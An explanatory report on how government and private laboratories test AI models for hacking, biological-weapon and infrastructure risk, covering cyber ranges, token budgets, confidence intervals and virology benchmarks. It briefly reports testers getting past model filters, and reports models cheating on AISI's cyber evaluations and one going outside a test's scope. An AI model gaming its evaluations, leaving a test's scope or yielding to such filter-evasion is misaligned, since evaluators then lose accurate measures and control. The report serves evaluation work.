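# Specialist laboratories for testing AI in cyber, biological and critical-infrastructure risk

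## What do specialist laboratories test, and who runs them?

Specialist AI testing laboratories measure whether an AI model could help someone break into computer networks, make a biological weapon, or disrupt physical systems such as power and water supplies. Some belong to governments; others are companies or nonprofits. They test models trained by developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Britain announced its government institute in November 2023, and the United States, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore now have similar bodies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

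The laboratories' basic test is the capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do. Alignment evaluations look at how a model tends to behave, and safeguard tests check whether its filters stop people from misusing it. The distinction matters because a model can be dangerous even when it does exactly what its user asks, and breaking rules doesn't necessarily make it dangerous, as *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains.

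### What the results are for

Developers use capability evaluations to decide whether to release a model, what safeguards it needs and how closely to guard it against theft. If a model is very good at hacking or biology, the developer might train it to decline such work for the general public, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The developer can also withhold the model, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it announced Mythos but kept it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. Several developers have adopted voluntary policies that set out in advance which precautions they will take in response to particular test results.

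Governments want the results too, to prepare for what is coming. The tests do not certify that an AI system is safe. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in October 2024, said the science was too young for that. Two years later, developers and outside evaluators were still telling NPR that their methods could not ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

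Laboratories prefer to test a model before the public can use it, because a result that arrives after the launch cannot affect the decision to launch. Early testing also leaves time for repairs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving British and American government testers early versions of the filters it was building for its Claude models. The testers found several ways past the filters, and one discovery led Anthropic to restructure the whole system. However, a single early test can go out of date. When UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, still under the same name, the model completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before.

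Testers also ask for reduced-safeguard models, which have some or all of their misuse filters switched off. If a filtered model refuses a question about a pathogen, the tester learns that the filter works but very little about whether the model knew the answer. That matters because filters fail, and a determined attacker might eventually reach the abilities behind them. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that UK AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's then newest chatbot. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded, which let testers work out an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. A score from an unfiltered model is an upper limit, and an ordinary user of the public version will usually get less.

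### The terms of a test

A test begins with a threat model, which states who might cause harm, by what route, and which step an AI model could make easier. The Israeli technology news site CTech described one scenario from the testing company Irregular, in which a malicious employee wants a model's help to reach sensitive data in the employer's database. The result depends on which actor the test assumes. CSIS pictures each actor partway up a ladder of skills, money, materials and equipment, with harm becoming feasible at some higher point. A model may supply some of what the actor lacks. Good laboratory advice does little for a novice who has no laboratory, but may do more for a trained insider who already works in one.

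Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This result covers writing a protocol, not carrying one out. The comparison group matters because people use the word "uplift" loosely. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* defines it as help beyond what a person already knows, which is easier for a model to provide than help beyond what the same person could find with a search engine.

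The most direct way to measure uplift is a human uplift study, usually a randomised controlled trial in which some participants get the model and others do not. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run such trials and discussed 16 studies. Biology was the most common subject, and the median study had 110 participants. Some of these studies find no improvement.

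Testers can't responsibly ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a proxy task, which is harmless but needs the same skills as the dangerous one. For example, they might ask participants to grow a harmless microbe using techniques that are also needed to work with a dangerous one. If the skills don't match closely, the test can overstate or understate the risk. AISI says that evaluators must work with specialists to show that a proxy is a valid substitute for the harmful task.

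Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. A model with a command line, a set of hacking tools and many hours of computing time will often solve problems that it fails when asked once in a chat window. Testers can also use better prompts and additional training. UK AISI reports that its work with Irregular found that evaluators need large computing budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks. A failed test may therefore mean that the model lacks the skill or that the tester didn't try hard enough. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune their methods on the same tasks they later score, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

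The simplest cyber test is the capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking task in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of data. For example, it might have to break into a practice web server and return a string of characters stored there, which a computer can check automatically. A cyber range is a larger simulated network of several machines, on which a model must chain many steps together. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges, one for a 32-step attack on a corporate network and one for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The corporate attack would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

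People often confuse two further terms, sandbox and scope, which both concern the limits of a test. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions away from other systems. For example, a laboratory might run each model inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with no access to the laboratory's own files. Scope is the set of targets and actions that the test permits. A test could allow a model to attack every machine in a simulated company and to download tools from the internet, but forbid it to contact real people. A model can go outside the scope without breaking out of the sandbox. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes such a case, in which the testers had deliberately left the internet connection open.

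These methods require very different amounts of work. In 2024 AISI described three tiers of testing that it was still piloting. Automated tests come first and take a few days. Surprising results lead to one or two weeks of manual testing, and a large jump in ability can justify several weeks of expert probing, sometimes with an uplift study. Most models will never undergo the most intensive tests.

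### Who does the testing

UK AISI is among the largest government laboratories, with roughly 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, their safeguards and their ability to manipulate people, and reports its findings to the British government and the models' developers. It has no regulatory power, but developers give it unusual access. The New York Times reported that, in April 2026, it was the only government body outside the United States to have received Mythos for safety testing.

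Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the name changed after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

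By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026) reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST is taking comments on the centre's draft guide to evaluating uplift until 22 February 2027.

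Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a private company that specialises in cyber. It runs simulations that test whether a model could carry out attacks and how well the model withstands them. Its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government among those it has worked with. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that Irregular was the common link when models from four developers got into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026.

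SecureBio is a nonprofit that does for biology much of what Irregular does for cyber. It is best known for the Virology Capabilities Test, which compares models with human experts, and it has built several other tests that it does not publish. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its evaluations, and that it has contracts with the American centre and the European Union's AI Office. It also tests models before release, sometimes on short schedules. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra, although independent evaluations often need at least 20, according to a voluntary standard for evaluators.

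Contractors also do part of the biological work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model in May 2025, credits the consulting firm Deloitte, the scientific contractor Signature Science and SecureBio with developing long virology tasks for AI agents. Developers hire firms like these, which can supply specialists the developers may not employ themselves.

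The US Department of Energy's national laboratories offer weapons scientists and secure facilities that few others have. In November 2024, ten of them joined the newly formed TRAINS Taskforce, a federal group of experts on AI and national security that the American centre convenes. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a project with OpenAI that same year to study how models help people with physical laboratory work. Much of what the national laboratories know about weapons is classified, so little information about their testing is public.

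METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies how well models complete long tasks on their own and whether they might escape human control. It works with developers on models that are not yet public, and does not specialise in biology or infrastructure. Other laboratories turn to it for a second opinion, and UK AISI said it intended to have METR independently review AISI's own 2026 incident.

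Cyber and biology each have a dedicated laboratory in this group, but infrastructure has none, and testing there depends mostly on organisations whose main work is in other areas. In infrastructure testing, "operational technology" means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. In the table, "success" means the model, or a person using it, completes the test task.

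| Field | What counts as success | What could go wrong during the test | Facility needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | The model retrieves the flag, or completes the steps of an attack on a simulated network | The model attacks real computers or people outside the scope | A cyber range inside a sandbox, with controlled internet access and live monitoring |
| Biology | The model matches experts on specialist questions, or people with the model do better at a proxy task than people without it | Hazardous answers or test questions leak; a participant has an accident at the bench | Secure computers for written tests; a supervised biology laboratory for physical work |
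| Critical infrastructure | The model reaches a controller and changes a simulated or test-bench physical process | Commands reach working equipment, causing damage, injury or loss of service | A simulated plant, or a test bench with real controllers and no link to a live system |

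## How is a model's ability to hack measured?

Testers began by asking models questions about hacking. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's own work, Ghanem (2025) said that many evaluations took this form in 2023. Question sets take few resources to run and are easy to mark, but they only measure what a model knows, and a model that can explain an attack might not be able to carry one out. UK AISI moved early to tests in which the model has to act. The institute often had only a short time with a new model before launch, and automated tasks let testers learn as much as possible in that time.

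Talking to a model still has some use because it can reveal an ability that no existing test covers. An expert might play an unskilled attacker, ask the model how to achieve some harmful effect, and press for detail wherever the answers look worrying. This produces an impression rather than a score. In early 2025 AISI's experts also graded malicious code by hand because they found this was still the quickest way to judge it.

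### Single hacking tasks

Capture-the-flag exercises are easy to mark automatically, and because people also play them for sport, the public ones already have data on how long a human needs. However, players publish their solutions, which may end up in a model's training data. AISI therefore also commissions private exercises, which let it test the skills it is most concerned about, and has people attempt them for comparison.

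AISI had 95 of these narrow tasks in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and 96 by July. They cover skills such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code). AISI sorts the tasks into four tiers by the experience a person would need to solve them. It compares new models with old ones on a subset of 70 tasks, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* breaks down by tier.

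The table combines that breakdown with the results of a separate test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, which The Decoder reported in *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Tokens are the chunks of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes.

| Tier | Experience a person would need | Tasks in the 70-task subset | Mythos Preview's success rate | Token budget per attempt |
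|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security experience | 18 | About 95% | 2.5 million |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 | About 85% | 2.5 million |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 | About 93% | 50 million |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 | 73% | 50 million |

Mythos Preview did better on practitioner tasks than on the easier apprentice tasks, probably because it could use 20 times as many tokens on the practitioner tasks.

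Models succeeded at under 9% of apprentice tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, an announcement from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT). No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert tier. AISI listed Mythos Preview at 68.6% in the same comparison, but had put it at 73% in an earlier report. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds on a reverse-engineering task that might take a human expert 12 hours.

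AISI also converts its scores into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends.

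These estimates are rough. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The suite also had too few hard tasks, which was a bigger problem. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Researchers call a test saturated when models pass nearly everything in it, and it can then no longer measure or rank their ability.

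The flag is also a weak score because it is all or nothing. A model that does nine-tenths of the work and then gets stuck scores the same as one that never gets started. Testers can divide a task into checkpoints, or read the transcript to see where the model went wrong. AISI's experts sometimes also give a model hints to find out how close it is to a solution. A correct flag can mislead too. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers need to check how a model got the flag before they credit it with the skill.

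### Finding flaws and using them

Many attacks depend on a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit, which is the code or method that uses it. Testers can measure a model's ability to find vulnerabilities and its ability to exploit them separately or together. According to Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight*, a typical task in 2024 pointed the model to the part of a system that contained a vulnerability and asked the model to find and exploit it. The model could therefore skip much of the search that a real attacker would have to do.

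Irregular's private tests started with what the company calls atomic tasks, which each cover one basic skill, such as breaking weak encryption or analysing how two machines communicate. Irregular avoids any overlap with public exercises. Its paper *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes steady gains on the easy and medium tasks over 18 months. Success on the hard tasks rose later, from near zero to roughly 60%. Irregular also developed SOLVE, a system for scoring task difficulty, which Anthropic used when it tested Claude Opus 4.5 on finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits.

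A model can find a flaw in software and still be far from a successful attack. A company may have set up the software so that the flawed code never runs, an outsider may be unable to reach it, or it may lead to nothing the attacker wants. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* makes this argument about the flaws that models discover in real software, which developers often present as evidence of ability. These discoveries make poor test scores because they depend on which software the testers chose, what tools they supplied and luck. Once someone discloses a flaw, testers cannot fairly use it again on the next model.

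Irregular found that recent models were passing most of its single tasks, including many it had rated as hard. It therefore built a Scenario Evaluation Suite, in which a model has to chain several skills into a whole operation modelled on real attacks. No model it had tested could solve the suite when Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* introduced it in late 2025. In 2026 the company went further with FrontierCyber, which puts real systems, with no planted flaws, into a controlled environment so that it can repeat the test exactly.

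### How a range works

AISI also moved from single tasks to cyber ranges. Ghanem explained that a capture-the-flag exercise usually runs on a handful of small Linux systems that can all connect to one another. A company's network has Windows machines, firewalls between departments and many systems that don't help an attacker get further. An intruder has to explore, backtrack, and use what they learn in one part of the network to get into another. Much of this is too boring to put in a competition for humans, but it may be where models struggle most.

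AISI builds a range on powerful physical servers, using software that simulates many complete computers. Each simulated computer can have its own operating system, and the builders decide which machines can reach which others. They then arrange flaws and clues so that the network makes sense as a whole. A document on one machine, for example, might reveal how another part of the network works. Software can generate ranges automatically by combining stock flaws, but Ghanem said that this makes it very hard to create that kind of coherent story. In AISI's ranges, the attacker starts with a foothold in the network, so the tests do not measure how well a model can gain that first access.

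Few people can build such networks well, and most of them are busy defending real ones. Ranges made for training humans are more common, but they often steer the player towards a single flaw. AISI hired the American security company SpecterOps to design and build some of its ranges. According to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the company bases its scenarios on attacks its staff have carried out to test clients' security.

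AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a corporate network. The network has about 20 machines in four separate sections, and the steps run from scouting to full takeover. AISI averages the number of steps a model completes per attempt and counts full takeovers separately. The average helps compare models that never finish. In April 2026, for example, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

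A step count treats every step as equal and does not show why a model stopped. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI said a stall like this might mean the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going.

In its original paper, AISI tested seven models on this range and on "Cooling Tower", its simulated industrial site. No model had finished either range before April 2026, when Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. That spring GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish it, in 2 of 10 attempts. In May AISI gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10, and a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10. By summer OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the range, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to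 The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

On 1 December 2026 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had since beaten a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to take administrative control of the research network. SpecterOps helped to build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security. Unlike in "The Last Ones", the builders did not plant a route for an attacker to find.

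GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, the summer's best model on the older range, failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

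How a model succeeds also matters, because on a range with a planted route it might do so by recognising the kind of trail that designers like to leave. On Zero Energy, the models formed theories about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

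### How much computing to allow

All these scores depend on how long the tester lets the model work. Every evaluation has a limit, set in tokens, time, money or turns (rounds in which the model takes an action and sees the result). Until late 2025 the limit rarely mattered, because most models got confused or stuck long before they reached it. That changed with the models of November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

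AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed a model's earlier work so that the model would not lose track during a long attempt. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Across all of AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

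The success rate rises with the logarithm of the token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds a little over 5 points. The next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. The pattern cannot continue indefinitely because success rates cannot exceed 100%. AISI also noted that its samples were too small to estimate the true rates precisely.

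The effect is even larger on ranges. No model in a later AISI study could finish "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A laboratory that stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have reported that no model could finish it. AISI allows 100 million, and an attempt of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

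A lower limit is sometimes more useful. AISI caps its time-horizon tests at only 2.5 million tokens because the newest models would otherwise succeed so often that it could not calculate a horizon. A fixed cap also makes it easier to compare models over time. But newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones do, so a low cap understates the progress between them. A government that wants to know what an attacker could achieve needs results from tests with a high limit.

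Irregular suggests choosing the limit by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $60 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $300. This figure is high when the limit is very low, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already made a mistake they can't recover from. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice, and that cost is a rough estimate of what an attacker would have to pay.

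Results from METR suggest that this steady improvement may not hold for all software engineering tasks. AISI wants evaluators to publish their budget limits with their scores, so that readers can tell a weak model from one that ran out of budget. Some organisations do this, but the practice is not yet consistent.

### What 2 successes in 10 attempts can show

Models behave differently each time they attempt a task, so a handful of attempts gives only a rough idea of how often they would succeed. GPT-5.5's first result on "The Last Ones" was 2 successes in 10 attempts, or 20%, but a model with a true success rate of 10% or 40% could easily get the same result.

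A confidence interval puts limits on this uncertainty. The usual textbook formula works badly with so few attempts, and here it would give a range that starts below zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids this. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of attempts and *z* as 1.96 for 95% confidence, the formula is:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

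Setting *p* to 0.2 and *n* to 10 gives a centre of 0.283 and a half-width of 0.227. The interval therefore runs from about 6% to 51%. If a laboratory repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate. The same formula gives these intervals for AISI's other results:

| Model | Range | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
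| GPT-5.5, first report | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

GPT-5.5's 2 successes in 10 attempts show that it can complete the attack, since a model can't get through 32 steps by accident. They don't establish that it succeeds one time in five, or that it is worse than a model with 3 successes. Even the jump from 3 to 6 successes between versions of Mythos Preview is weak evidence on its own, because two models with identical abilities would differ by that much or more in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. AISI had other evidence that the newer version was better, since it also finished "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one could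 not.

If a model fails all 10 attempts at a task, the confidence interval for its success rate still reaches 28%, so the laboratory cannot conclude that the model is unable to do the task. Even a low success rate matters because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 6% chance of success, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 46% of the time. With a 20% chance per attempt, that rises to about 89%.

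More attempts narrow the interval, but slowly. With 8 successes in 40 attempts, it would run from about 10% to 35%. At $85 each, 40 attempts would cost $3,400 instead of $850. AISI has released a tool called optstop that repeats a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where it is already clear.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, so the range has to be reset before each one. Otherwise, one attempt can build on another. In the tests in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made against the same target. The interval also covers only chance variation between attempts on this range, with this budget, so it can't be used to predict how the model would do against another company's network.

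### The missing defenders

The ranges of spring 2026 had no security team or defensive software to stop an intruder, and they did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. RAND concluded from its own tests that evaluators need environments with active defenders, and warned that ranges of passive, vulnerable machines might soon be saturated. Ghanem had raised the same problem at AISI in early 2025, when he said a model's ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing he would want to check.

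AISI accepted the objection and limited its claims. In April it said that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This finding is still useful because many real networks are weakly defended. AISI also promised harder ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and real-time response to incidents.

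Zero Energy has strict controls on administrator accounts, protected internal traffic and automated security software on its machines, but no person or AI system watched the network or responded to what the models did. AISI had also turned off one set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the most recent security updates. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though they still had no passwords. Mathur says in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that future versions will correct the router mistake.

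Other features of the test may have made the result too low. AISI thinks better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve performance, and called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Zero Energy also had none of the old, forgotten systems that make many company networks easier to attack. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said it may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

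Haigh said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-secured organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Both judgements fit the evidence. An alert team would have had time to act, since the median attempt lasted 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A company that does not monitor its network overnight would have had much less chance of stopping an attack, especially GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

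AISI plans to strengthen the network's internal barriers in the next version of Zero Energy and to test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. Neither change would add a security team that responds to attacks.

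## How is biological risk tested on a computer?

Testers start from a threat model, list the skills an attacker would need, and test an AI model on each skill separately. A cyber laboratory can let a model attack an imitation company from start to finish, but biology has no safe equivalent. Testing the whole harmful outcome would require someone to make a dangerous pathogen and find out whether it spread, because nobody can yet simulate living things well enough to show whether a design would work.

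According to Cai (2025) in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, each SecureBio test measures one capability, such as using biological software or solving problems at the laboratory bench, and a set of tests covers one route to an attack. If experts later worry about a different route, SecureBio can recombine its existing tests.

Laboratories also have to decide which capabilities to test for. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend testing for capabilities instead of working from a list of named pathogens. A list is a clear rule, but it misses new threats because biologists can now use parts of one organism to give new traits to another. They would test first for capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, because a transmissible disease can keep spreading, while a toxin harms only the people exposed to it.

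A model might pass separate tests of each step and still be unable to put the steps together. Mueller and Donoughe reported that AI agents could use protein-design software effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently across a multi-step workflow.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The simplest biological tests are multiple-choice questions about facts, but an attacker would need more than facts. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* explains that knowing why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one takes experience that a textbook alone can't provide.

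SecureBio and its research partners built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure this practical skill. Each of its 322 questions describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions focus on dual-use methods, which are useful in medicine but could also help an attacker. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

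Virologists wrote the questions and other experts reviewed them. Each question had to be important, difficult, validated and multimodal (combining text with images), according to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*. "Important" meant a competent laboratory researcher should know the answer. "Difficult" meant a web search was unlikely to find the answer, according to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*.

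About three dozen virologists then answered questions matched to their own specialties, with internet access, and averaged 22.1%. The score is low partly because a question can have several correct answers, and the person or model must select all of them. If a question had five statements to accept or reject, someone guessing at random would get it fully right about once in 32 attempts.

Models already outscored the average virologist when SecureBio published these results in April 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 38.6%.

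In 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro became the first model in SecureBio's tests to beat every virologist who had taken part, a group of about three dozen people who each answered only part of the test. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 followed in April with 52.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in June. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% in Anthropic's own test, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the company's safety report. Hindustan Times reported in May that the latest models scored 55% to 61%.

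Small differences between these scores mean little because developers don't all run the test the same way. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' safety reports with a checklist of what such reports should disclose. The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any one test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, uses only the 107 VCT questions that don't need an image and counts 279 questions in the full test instead of 322.

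A model's own score is also a poor measure of how much it helps a person. Biology novices who took the test with AI help averaged only 28% in a study by the American company Scale AI.

### SecureBio's assessments in 2026

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had switched off the external filters that block biological questions, but the model could still refuse on its own. The assessment combined four sets of questions, two sets of agent tasks and long conversations with experts. SecureBio tested the next model in June and published the results in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The table compares the two models on the question sets.

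| Question set | What it covers | Human experts | GPT-5.5, pre-release | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical problems in virology | 22.1% on average | 52.0% | About 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory uses | All below GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | About 60% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with a few pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse | Median below 31% | 64.7% | — |
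| World-Class Biology | Rare knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | Under 15% | 53.2% | About 68% |

Refusals make some scores hard to compare. SecureBio often reports a corrected score, which counts only the questions that a model answered. If a model answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 8 right, its corrected score is 80%, although it answered only 8% of the full test correctly. Claude Opus 4 beat GPT-5.5 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test by this measure, but Claude Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of the questions. The few it answered may have been easier than the rest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a reduced-safeguard model without the trained tendency to refuse.

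SecureBio tests refusals separately with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts. A model should refuse the dangerous prompts and answer the ordinary biology questions. After its limited release, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best systems refuse more than 90%.

### Written answers and expert judgement

Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model would think of the right answer unprompted. World-Class Biology therefore has 96 questions that require written answers. SecureBio marks the answers against a rubric, which lists the points a good answer must include and the errors it must not contain.

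Anthropic uses longer tasks, which test whether an agent can plan the whole of a complex process for acquiring a pathogen. *RSP Evaluations* summarises results in which models scored between 0.79 and 1.00 on these tasks, leaving little room to measure improvement.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model freely, as they do in cyber tests. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours with the two versions of GPT-5.5. In one conversation, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study, then correctly interpreted two of the study's figures. In another, it misread a paper and kept defending the mistake until the expert pointed it out.

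The experts also found that the model usually gave high-level answers to risky questions and withheld practical detail. SecureBio concluded that this probably limits the help a novice would get, but that an experienced scientist might still benefit from the general direction. Describing a request as harmless sometimes weakened the refusals. SecureBio didn't systematically test how easily a determined user could get around them.

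Anthropic also has experts grade long reports that other experts write with a model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a November 2026 post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results for Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, on bacteriophages (viruses that infect only bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. Their equivalent estimate for reports written with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. However, no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model exaggerated the novelty of small changes to existing work and cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

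These exercises reveal more than a test score, but they depend on a few people's opinions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined Anthropic's chemical and biological (CB) tests of an earlier model. It agreed with the company's overall conclusion, but noted that the exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts and that only three had assessed the chemical risk. It also called for an outside check, since Anthropic had not disclosed one for these risks.

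### Agents that use biological software

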